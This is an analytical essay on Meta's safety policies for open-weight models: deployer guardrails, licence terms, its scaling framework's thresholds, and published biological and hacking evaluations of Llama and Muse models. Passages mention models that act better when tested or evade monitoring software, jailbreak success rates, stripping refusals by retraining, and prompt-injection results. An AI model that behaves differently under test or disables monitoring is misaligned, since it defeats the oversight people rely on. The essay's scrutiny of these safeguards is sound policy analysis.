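Meta worded the rule most firmly in the Llama 3.1 model card of July 2024, where it wrote that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that it expected anyone building an agent to add safeguards. Its example applications came with Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard and Code Shield switched on, which Meta said was meant to make good practice easier to adopt. In that month's edition of the guide, Meta said companies could adapt the default settings to their own use. Companies also had new responsibilities. If they connected Llama to outside tools, they had to check that those services were trustworthy, and if they fine-tuned it for a language beyond the eight it supported, they had to make it safe in that language.

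Meta took the same approach with Llama 4 in 2025. Its *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists the same three kinds of protection as tools that developers should deploy. Meta renamed its guide the Developer Use Guide and, on the guide's web page, recommended following it.

By 2026 Meta's wording was softer. Unsloth, a fine-tuning software company, reproduces Meta's August model card in *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, its hosted copy of the model. Meta "strongly" recommends running Muse Glimmer inside a larger system, with guardrails "as required or appropriate". For agents, where it had expected safeguards in 2024, it now recommends protections such as asking a person to confirm any action that cannot be undone. The card is stricter about children, and makes anyone whose product may be used by under-18s responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them.

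The October card for Muse Spark Open also recommends guardrails suited to the specific use. But Meta gave the model extra safety training for when it runs without them, which it said was because the weights were open. This partly departs from the original rule, because Meta has taken on a little more of the safety work itself. It seems to accept that some people will run the model without guardrails.

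### What is binding and what is advice

Meta's binding terms mostly list what deployers may not do with a model. Its requests that deployers add filters appear in model cards and guides, which are advisory.

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed to it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Meta can change the rules by editing the linked policy, and that users must then follow the new version. Meta's earlier *USE POLICY* for Llama 3.2 banned people from intentionally removing safety measures. Read literally, that would cover fine-tuning a model to stop it from refusing requests.

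Licences differ a good deal, even between two Meta models released in the same year:

| Open-weight release | Licence | Limits on what people may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Acceptable use policy |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Acceptable use policy |
| Most DeepSeek models | MIT | None in the licence |
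| Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences. They set conditions for passing on copies, such as keeping the copyright notice, and disclaim any warranty. They don't restrict what people use the software for. In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta rules out any use that the Apache licence prohibits, which adds almost no restrictions. A company could run Muse Glimmer as an agent with no guardrails and still comply with the licence, though it would have to obey the law.

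With Muse Spark Open, Meta went back to a custom licence. According to Lambert, its terms also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it, so a fine-tuned copy should carry the same restrictions. None of the main terms he lists requires a filter.

DeepSeek and Alibaba let deployers of these models choose their own safeguards. For DeepSeek's customers, this matters most when they switch from the company's own service to a downloaded copy, because the filters run on DeepSeek's servers and aren't part of the download. Customers who want to replace those filters must do so themselves, and the MIT licence doesn't require them to.

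Mistral's usage policy is stricter, at least as written. According to ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition*, Mistral forbids users of its products to create malware, exploit vulnerabilities or try to get around its safety filters. ConductAtlas found this type of clause on only 2 of the 352 platforms it tracks. It also notes that Mistral makes no exception for authorised security research, so a company that tests the filters with good intentions could breach the policy. The clause probably matters most on Mistral's own services, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no Mistral filter to get around, only the refusals trained into the model.

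Advice can still have legal consequences. ConductAtlas argues that Meta's statement about Llama 4 creates a documented expectation, and that an organisation that ignored it could face questions after a safety failure. Some laws also impose duties on deployers whatever the licence says. The Llama licence makes the licensee solely responsible for deciding how to use the model. This would not normally stop an injured third party from suing Meta, although the claim might fail for other reasons. ConductAtlas therefore goes too far when it concludes that the licence prevents anyone from attributing the resulting harm to Meta.

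### The case for leaving safeguards to deployers

A deployer knows what its product is for and who uses it. In its 2024 guides, Meta gave the example of a model that has a policy against helping with scams and is asked how a Ponzi scheme works. Refusing would not help someone trying to avoid such a scheme, but a full explanation might help a fraudster. Meta argued that blocking more harmful content also means blocking more harmless content, and that this trade-off is probably unavoidable. It therefore wanted each company to choose its own balance.

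A little arithmetic shows why the right balance varies. Suppose a guard model gives a message a probability *p* of being harmful. Wrongly blocking a harmless message costs *C*, and letting a harmful one through costs *H*. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of allowing the message is *pH*. Blocking is the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a harmful answer is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 0.2, the figure suggested earlier for a children's homework helper. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, as for the crime novelists' tool. A single refusal policy trained into the weights can't suit both products, and neither can a single external filter. Meta acknowledges that no one guardrail can prevent every risk, and it advises companies to check all inputs and outputs against their own content rules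 and to combine its tools with others.

Filters are also easier to change than weights. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a company can add a rule to its filter the same day and protect all of its users, without waiting for a corrected model. Companies that run a service also have account records, so they can notice that one customer has tried 50 versions of the same dangerous question and suspend the account, while the model usually has only the current conversation as input.

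Meta has also argued that doing too much during training can backfire. If a developer removes most harmful material from the training data, the model may later fail to recognise such material, and safety fine-tuning may work less well. This is a reason to be cautious about broadly filtering toxic text, but a weaker objection to removing a few narrow kinds of technical knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious.

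The rule has support outside Meta too. The AI Alliance is an industry group that Meta helped to found. Its guide, *Safety for Your AI Systems*, recommends Meta's guide as a starting point and discusses how cultural norms and users' intentions affect what counts as safe.

### Malicious users and small companies

The rule works badly when the deployer wants to cause harm. Someone who downloads a model to write ransomware has no reason to install a filter, and a model card won't deter them. A licence that forbids this use gives Meta grounds to sue, but Meta can use them only if it finds out who did it.

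The arithmetic above also assumes that the losses from a harmful answer fall on the deployer. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent, the victims are people who never used the product. Counting their losses makes *H* enormous. If *H* is a million times *C*, the threshold falls to about one in a million for both the homework helper and the novelists' tool. So the argument that every product needs its own policy is much weaker for the most severe risks. Nearly all deployers would want the same refusals, and only the developer can put them in every copy. A few users, such as vaccine laboratories, need help with dangerous biology, but a developer could give them access to a separate model after checking who they are.

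Meta defended the release of Muse Glimmer by comparing its capabilities with those of other models. It found that Muse Glimmer did about as well on biology and chemistry tests as others of its size. The model scored below the much larger Kimi K3 on all six tests, though by only 1.7 percentage points on a test of laboratory protocols. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. This is a better defence than pointing to guardrails, because it holds even if an attacker removes every safeguard. But it relies on other companies having already released something more dangerous, so it can't justify releasing the strongest open model. It also becomes easier to make each time anyone publishes a powerful model.

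Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but this will mainly stop casual misuse by people who run the model without modifying it.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a broader argument in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that the only safe path is to concentrate AI in a few hands. On this view, giving everyone capable models also strengthens the people who defend against misuse. That is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It is less convincing for a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than downloading a model.

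Small companies may have good intentions but no safety staff, and the work that Meta described in 2023 would keep several specialists busy. A filter costs money to run, adds delay and annoys customers when it blocks harmless messages, so a two-person startup might reasonably decide to launch first and add one later. Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on consumer hardware without a network connection, so its deployer will often be one person with a laptop, who is even less able to do this work.

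Defenders of the rule can answer that Meta's tools are free and that its safety training reduces the work left for others, which Meta listed among the training's aims in the Llama 3.1 card. This answer was most convincing in 2024, when Meta's example applications included the filters by default. It is weaker for Muse Glimmer, whose card suggests human confirmation for irreversible actions but names no filter or guard model to install.

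Hosting companies also make it harder to tell who the deployer is. Meta listed seven services in its announcement through which customers could use Muse Spark Open on launch day, including Together AI, Groq and OpenRouter. A startup that builds an app on one of these services doesn't run the model, and the host knows little about the app. A recommendation addressed to whoever "deploys" the model doesn't specify which of them should act, so each could assume that the other is filtering. Meta did not mention in its announcement whether any of the seven services filters traffic by default.

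### What deployers do in practice

There is little evidence of how deployers behave, and most of it is indirect. In April 2024, Meta reported millions of download requests for Llama 2, but that figure doesn't show how many of the people who requested the model also installed a filter.

Even a direct comparison between downloads of Llama Guard and downloads of the models it protects would be hard to interpret. One copy of a guard model can protect several products. A company may use Microsoft's filters instead, which would not appear in the count. Automated tests can download the same file hundreds of times. A very low ratio of Llama Guard downloads to model downloads would suggest that many deployers skip Meta's filter, but they might still use another one.

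Default settings are a better clue, since many people keep them. Unsloth's page for Muse Glimmer gives ready-made commands for running the model with several popular programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Docker. Each command starts the model without a guard model. Meta's strong recommendation to add guardrails appears further down the page, so someone who copies the first command and stops reading gets only the protections in the weights. This is one page for one model, and a company preparing a commercial product would probably do more than paste in a command.

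Meta required companies that used Llama to display its branding, but Lambert's impression is that almost no one complies with this kind of rule. If companies ignore a binding licence term that costs them almost nothing, they may be even less likely to follow advice that requires money and staff. But a branding notice mainly benefits Meta, while a filter can save a company from publishing something embarrassing or illegal, so companies that serve the public have their own reasons to use one.

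Researchers could test whether the hosting services run their own filters by sending the same set of harmful requests to Muse Spark Open on all seven services and to a downloaded copy with no filter. A service that blocked far more requests than the unfiltered copy would probably have its own filter. If all seven gave much the same answers as the unfiltered copy, any filtering would be up to the companies building on those services.

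## Meta's risk framework and its decisions to withhold or release weights

For the most severe risks, Meta sets its own conditions for releasing a model rather than leaving everything to deployers. These conditions are in a safety framework that Meta called the Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026 and the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework by October 2026. Over the same period, Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best models. The framework may have caused that change, or Meta may have rewritten the framework to suit plans it already had.

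### From catastrophic outcomes to tests

Meta (2025) wrote the first version of its risk framework to follow up on safety pledges it had signed in Seoul in May 2024. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, kept the same basic method. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and describes threat scenarios that could lead to them. It then works out which abilities a model would need in each scenario and tests for them.

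One such outcome is the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one scenario, a small group learns enough science to carry out complex laboratory procedures. A model could help such a group if it had graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and could explain technical material to non-experts, so Meta looks for these abilities, among others.

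Meta's framework includes an outcome only if there is an identifiable path to it, the harm would be devastating, the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair, and the outcome is "net new". In 2025, an outcome was net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and resources. In 2026, Meta changed the test to whether anyone could do so with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. This closes a gap in the 2025 wording, under which AI models that people could already download arguably counted as existing tools, so each dangerous release could have shrunk the list of risks in scope.

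The first version of Meta's framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. The second added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta concentrates on two ways this could begin. Tests before release might stop predicting how a model behaves afterwards, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or a model in use might evade or disable the software that monitors it. Meta also lists nuclear and radiological risks and the control of physical machines such as drone swarms, but only as subjects for research, with no binding thresholds.

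Meta also redefined the hacking risks in its framework. The 2025 version covered a model that could break into a fully updated company network protected by the best available security practices. In the 2026 version, the network needs only the security typical of its kind, which is easier to defeat, but the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

### "Uniquely enable" and "substantially contribute"

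The main test in the first version was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, by which Meta meant that the scenario would not occur without that model. In the second version, the main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome.

Suppose two models could each guide an amateur through making a toxin, and one is already available to download. The second model does not uniquely enable the attack, because the amateur could use the first, but it could still be a material factor for someone who used it. A competitor's release of an equally dangerous model can therefore lower the assessed risk of a company's own model if the test is whether the model uniquely enables an attack, but not if the test is whether it is a material factor.

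The change matters most at the critical level, the highest of Meta's three risk levels. In its change log, Meta presents "substantially contribute" as a replacement for "uniquely enable" at both the critical and high levels. But the old test for the high level was already close to the new one. It required "significant uplift", meaning a large improvement in someone's ability to carry out a key task, and did not require uniqueness.

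| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in that form of deployment: continue only with safeguards |
| High | The model gives significant uplift: do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
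| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | The model gives no significant uplift: release | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario: deploy |

The new actions differ from the old ones mainly in their default, though they sound much more permissive. The 2025 framework required Meta to stop or hold back while it looked for a solution. Meta could resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards, and it was supposed to reduce the risk of a high-rated model to moderate. The new framework directs Meta to go ahead once it has a solution, and requires it to check that the safeguards work.

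The 2025 version also allowed only a core research team to access a high-risk model. The 2026 version specifies "heightened access controls" but not who may have access. At the critical level, both versions require protection against theft only as far as it is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide how much security meets that standard.

Meta assesses a model's risk based partly on how it plans to release the model. It could find the same weights too risky to offer for download but acceptable to run as an online service, because it can filter requests and suspend accounts only on a service it runs. A high risk rating therefore gives Meta a reason to withhold the weights even when it is willing to sell access to the model.

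### Who decides

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" decided whether to deploy a model. Meta now gives that decision to two named positions, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They assign the risk level from tests done before safeguards are applied, and either of them can approve a model for deployment, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. But elsewhere in the framework, Meta says deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval.

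This makes it clearer who is responsible, but it does not make the decision independent of the people building the models. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads model development, and the Director reports to him. An internal governance team periodically reviews risk management and the board oversees compliance, but Meta does not explicitly give either one a veto over a particular model.

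Meta was also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation. Every report would go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so the Director would receive even reports that the Director had approved an unsafe model.

### Testing a model that others can retrain

The framework's second version is much more specific about open weights. Meta says its tests of safeguards should assume competent, motivated attackers with whatever access the release gives them. For a closed model, these are people who try jailbreaks through the API. For open weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune a model, Meta "would additionally consider" attackers who can modify the model by training it further.

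Meta says that if it is considering releasing a model's weights, it will train the model on the relevant domain to estimate the most it could do in the wrong hands. For biology, this could mean removing the model's refusals, training it further on biological tasks, and measuring its performance. When testing agents, Meta says it will also provide suitable tools and a large token budget, and read the transcripts to find failures that an attacker could easily fix.

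Testers can train a model on biology to estimate how dangerous it could become. They can also train it to comply with harmful requests, then check how many it still refuses, to measure whether its safeguards survive. A model whose safeguards don't survive could still be safe to release if training it on biology revealed little dangerous ability.

If the first test shows high risk, however, an open release becomes very hard to justify. Meta would have to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, even though attackers can retrain the model and remove any filter around it. The requirement to "consider" retraining is also loose for such an important step, because Meta could meet it by discussing retraining in a threat-modelling workshop without running the experiment.

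Meta's 2025 clauses on safeguards were still an improvement. The company listed fine-tuning, misuse filtering, geographic restrictions and staged release as examples of safeguards. It also promised to take account of tools that attackers might add to a model, but did not explicitly mention attackers who retrain the model.

### What the numerical thresholds allow

The first version of Meta's framework had no numerical pass marks because Meta thought the science of evaluation could not yet support them, but the second version has a few.

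Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The model gets ten tries at each challenge. If it solves less than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its hacking risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and will not deploy the model in that form until harder tests are complete.

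If each try has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

Setting this equal to 0.75 gives *p* = 1 − 0.25^(1/10), or about 0.13. A model that fails about 87% of single attempts can therefore reach the threshold. That is reasonable for an early warning, since real attackers can also try again.

The 13% figure assumes that all the challenges are equally hard. A model that always solved three quarters of them and never solved the rest would also score 75%, but its average success rate per try would be 75%. With a mix of easy and hard challenges, a model at the threshold would have an average success rate between 13% and 75%.

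The harder tests are closer to real attacks. Meta would rate a model as high risk if, for example, it broke into one realistic company network from start to finish within ten tries without setting off standard alarms. A working attack on a critical flaw in popular software would also count.

Meta's example for biology tests refusals in models whose risk before safeguards is above moderate. It uses BioTIER, a set of questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that includes information useful for making biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time under normal conditions and at least 40% of the time against typical jailbreaks.

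At 40%, an attack gets an unsafe answer 60% of the time. If five tries are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

Even at the 80% safe-response rate for ordinary requests, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. To keep that chance below 5%, the model would have to respond safely about 99% of the time.

Repeated attempts are not fully independent, because a model may refuse some questions every time. In the extreme case, if the same 40% of questions always got safe responses, retrying would not help and the attacker would get unsafe answers to the other 60%. But an attacker can reword a question or switch to a different jailbreak, so a determined person could probably get unsafe answers to well over 60% of the questions. Some of those answers would also be wrong or too vague to use.

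Meta thus accounts for repeated attempts when it measures hacking ability, but not when it sets a pass mark for refusals. This matters more for open weights, because someone with a downloaded copy can try thousands of times without anyone noticing, while Meta can suspend a user of an online service who keeps asking about pathogens. Meta says it may raise the pass mark when the way a model is deployed increases the risk, but it gives no higher figure for open weights. It also describes the 80% and 40% figures as an illustration, so they are not firm commitments.

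Meta's loss-of-control thresholds set a low bar for further testing. One way a model can trigger it is by consistently completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, which many models could do by late 2026. Meta then checks, among other things, whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta. Its example pass marks for behaviour are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents, so a model could apparently misbehave in almost half of the agent tests and still pass that part.

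### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta's first decision under the new framework was to withhold the weights of Muse Spark, the company's first AI model in a year. The change log dates the framework to 7 April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented it on 8 April with a safety report on Muse Spark. The article *Life After Llama* described the decision to keep the weights closed as a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy.

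Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concludes that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. Some of those safeguards work only while Meta runs the model, so the conclusion supports releasing Muse Spark as a service but does not establish whether the weights would have been safe to publish.

Safety is a plausible reason for keeping the weights closed, and Meta's leaders had cited it before. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* reported that Mark Zuckerberg said in a 2025 policy paper that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models to the public because of safety concerns. Meta did withhold the weights, but developers can use its most advanced models through an API, so the statement was accurate only if "release" referred to the weights.

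In October, Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. Wang cited both security and performance as reasons, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. That explanation came six months after the decision on Muse Spark and concerned a different model, so it is only indirect evidence of what Meta was thinking in April.

Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the model closed, since other companies can use a closed model only through its developer. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the next version was available to outside developers through an API and could call external tools. Meta tested that version under the April framework too. The framework did not prevent Muse Spark's release in Meta's own assistant or its later release to a much wider group of users.

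Keeping the weights closed is compatible with Zuckerberg's promise to distribute superintelligence widely. In the essay containing that promise, he writes about giving every person the ability to direct superintelligence and an exceptionally capable personal agent, which a company can provide without releasing the weights.

### Muse Glimmer and the comparison with other models

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026, according to the search-software company Mixpeek. Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark, a larger closed model, by training it to reproduce Muse Spark's outputs. Muse Glimmer's open weights therefore carry some of Muse Spark's abilities.

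In the model card, which Unsloth reproduces, Meta says Muse Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the April framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework applies to models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also covers models at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model of Muse Glimmer's size would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

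The framework therefore did not require Meta to publish a preparedness report on Muse Glimmer. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk domains. It inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which was stronger and had the same ratings. For biology and chemistry, Meta ran new tests and compared the results with those of three other open-weight models:

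| Test | Muse Glimmer | Google's Gemma4-31B | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

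These scores broadly support Meta's claim that Muse Glimmer is in line with other models of its size. Gemma4-31B scores higher on four of the six tests. The main exception is ProtocolQA, where Muse Glimmer leads Gemma by 4.4 percentage points and Qwen by 11.1. Skill with laboratory protocols may matter more to attackers than knowledge of facts, because they can look up facts elsewhere.

Muse Glimmer fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker who wants to leave no record with a hosting company might choose it over Kimi K3 despite its lower scores. For such attackers, the two small models are a more useful comparison than Kimi K3 because they offer the same privacy.

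The argument also relies on a different baseline from the one Meta now uses to decide whether an outcome is "net new". Meta defended Muse Glimmer by comparing it with other AI models, which shows how much danger one more release adds. The "net new" test compares the world with AI to a world without it, which shows how much danger AI has added in total. Even if each release adds almost nothing to the previous one, a series of them could add up to a large increase.

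Meta also tested Muse Glimmer on its own suite, which focuses on the obstacles that would otherwise stop a real attacker, and again rated the risk moderate or lower. The card gives no scores for that suite, so outsiders can check this result less easily than those in the table. It also omits human experts' scores on the six tests, which would help show how much the model could teach a novice.

The card reports two numerical safety results, and Gemma did better than Muse Glimmer on both. On CI Memories, which tests whether an agent shares private information where it shouldn't, Muse Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. On the variant of AgentDojo, injections succeeded 25.6% of the time against Gemma, about 3 percentage points less often than against Muse Glimmer. These results matter to people who use the model as an agent, but they are little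 help in judging weapons risks. The case for release depended on Muse Glimmer's capabilities, and the card gives no refusal rate for dangerous questions in biology or chemistry.

### Muse Spark Open

In September, Meta had still not said publicly whether it would open its larger models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Six weeks later, Meta released the weights of an earlier version, Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. By then, Meta had also released Muse Wonder.

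It was still probably more capable than the model Meta had kept closed in April, since version 1.1 had improved on the original across a range of benchmarks. If the April version was too dangerous to open, something must have changed by October. Comparable open models from other companies could have reduced the marginal risk, but in its announcement Meta instead based its confidence on the additional safety training.

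Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement does not list any changes from the April version of the framework. Some of the structure seems to have remained. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a model card from the same week that covers the same three risk domains and still uses the high and moderate-or-lower ratings. In April, Meta promised to justify each update in a public change log, so any new thresholds should be explained there.

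Meta described Muse Spark Open's safeguards as strong in every risk category it measured. The announcement includes no refusal rates. It also mentions no test on a copy retrained to comply with harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the safeguards would survive such retraining.

Under the April rules, the model could have met the release thresholds in two ways. Meta may have found that the model's risk was moderate or lower even without safeguards and after training on dangerous subjects, in which case removing the refusals would matter much less. Or it may have found a high risk and decided that the extra safety training reduced it enough. The second conclusion would need evidence from retrained copies, because an attacker would start by removing the safety training.

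Retraining is also an ordinary use of this model. On the day the model was released, PyTorch, a widely used AI software project, announced support for adapting it through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Retraining an 816-billion-parameter model is too expensive for most amateurs, but one well-equipped group could do it and upload the result for everyone else.

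According to Mixpeek, Meta's official download is gated, which normally means that users must accept conditions or request access first. This gives Meta some record of who downloaded the weights, but only from its own page. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* offers a converted copy under the same licence, with commands for running it on a local computer.

The April framework requires a report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so Meta can publish its promised full report after the release. The framework also gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for a prompt update. But once people have downloaded the weights, outside experts who find a mistake in the report can only warn deployers about it.

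### Whether the framework constrained Meta

The order of events suggests that Meta changed its release plans before it changed its framework. Zuckerberg announced the move away from releasing the strongest models in 2025, well before the second framework. In the 2025 version, Meta stated that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The 2026 version omits this sentence and mentions sharing weights only where this is consistent with the framework. Meta dated that version one day before it presented Muse Spark, so it probably already knew that the launch would comply.

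The framework may still have shaped Meta's practices. A company may write down rules it already follows, and drafts could have guided the tests on Muse Spark for months. Meta also did some work that a purely commercial strategy would not obviously require, such as assessing Muse Glimmer and giving Muse Spark Open extra safety training, though both could also have helped its reputation.

None of the three decisions clearly proves that the framework constrained Meta, which would require a model that Meta wanted to release but held back because of the framework. Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it had both safety and commercial reasons to do so. Muse Glimmer fell outside the framework's definition. Meta opened Muse Spark Open once it had better models to sell, which is consistent with protecting its revenue and with cautiously learning from a closed release first.

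The framework seems to have influenced how Meta tests and documents its models more than which weights it publishes. Muse Wonder could provide a better test of whether the framework constrains releases. According to Pogorelec, Meta could not rule out that the model reaches the high level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and found the remaining risk moderate or lower with safeguards in place. Under the April rules, Meta could release the model's weights only with strong evidence that the safeguards hold up against people who can retrain it. If Meta wants to release Muse Wonder, it could wait for that evidence, or it could again adapt the framework to its plans by first rewriting the rules to permit the release.

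## What Meta has tested and published, from Llama to Muse Spark

Outsiders can judge Meta's risk ratings only by the tests it publishes. Meta published a few pages on the severe risks of its open Llama models, mostly without scores, and a report of more than 150 pages on Muse Spark, which it kept closed.

### Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta described its tests of Llama 3.1 in the model card and in a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For chemical and biological weapons, it ran an uplift study, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, secrecy and likelihood of success.

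Meta found no significant uplift and concluded that releasing the model carried little risk. But it did not publish the scores or the number of teams, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed. By a standard formula, a study with *n* teams in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. With 10 teams per group that is 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, and with 50 it is 0.56.

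To test whether Llama 3 helps people hack, Meta had 62 internal volunteers attempt one challenge using only the internet, then a similar one using both the internet and Llama 3. Half had experience in attacking systems. Neither half did significantly better with Llama 3, although practice on the first challenge should, if anything, have made the model look more helpful. In separate tests, Llama 3 could map a network by itself but failed to break into a vulnerable machine.

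Meta said much less about Llama 4 in April 2025. It wrote in the model card that it had used expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons, but gave no scores or conclusion. It also said the model would not plausibly enable a catastrophe through hacking, again without figures.

Meta published some test scores for Llama 4 a year after its release, in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which uses Llama 4 Maverick for comparison. Maverick scored 85.9% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, only 2.5 percentage points below Muse Spark. It was much further behind on practical work, scoring 26.1% to Muse Spark's 49.7% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. These results support the view that Llama 4 was less dangerous than later models, but people had been downloading it for a year by then. WMDP dates from 2024,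 so Meta could have published that score when it released Llama 4.

### Three versions of Muse Spark

When Meta launched Muse Spark, it promised that its new reports would explain its release decisions and where its evaluations had fallen short. The full report is dated 28 April 2026, almost three weeks after the launch.

Meta tested three versions. The first was the trained model without filters or product instructions. The second was a "helpful-only" version that had not gone through alignment training, which Meta used to estimate what the model could do if it refused less. The third was Meta AI, the public assistant, which adds Meta's own instructions, tools and filters to the model.

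Meta compared the results mainly with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It accessed these models through cloud services, with optional filters switched off for attack tests, but some of the providers' protections remained. Comparing them with Muse Spark by itself is therefore somewhat unfair to Meta.

The helpful-only version resembles a copy whose refusals an attacker has removed, but Meta did not train it further in dangerous subjects. Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning from the whole assessment because users had no access to the weights.

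### Chemical and biological risk before and after safeguards

Muse Spark did about as well as the other leading models, and much better than human experts, on tests of ordinary laboratory science. Such tests don't show whether a model would remove the obstacles that stop real attackers. Meta therefore worked with the AI company Faculty to write 44 tasks about those obstacles, such as producing an agent or avoiding discovery. Even the helpful-only version of Muse Spark often refused these tasks, so the testers used a jailbreak.

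For each task, another AI model graded up to ten answers against an expert's scoring guide. Meta called the answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average. It ran the same tasks on three unnamed open-weight models.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | At least possibly enabling: Muse Spark | At least possibly enabling: best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
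| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack, and rated the risk high before safeguards. The scores could be too high or too low. The models had no internet access or other tools, which probably lowered their scores, and the experts disagreed about how good an answer would have to be to help someone in practice. The best open-weight model also graded all the answers, including its own.

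The comparison implies that in April anyone could already download a model that did about as well on these tasks as one Meta rated high risk. Meta had a good reason not to name the downloadable model, since naming it would have told attackers which one to choose. But the omission also leaves companies that use the model unaware of the result.

After adding safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to moderate or below. Part of its evidence was that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of BioTIER's 501 questions about dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, by then more than a year old, refused 13.3%. Muse Spark still refused more than 90% under each of five fixed jailbreaks. Meta had not yet tested the biology safeguards against an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

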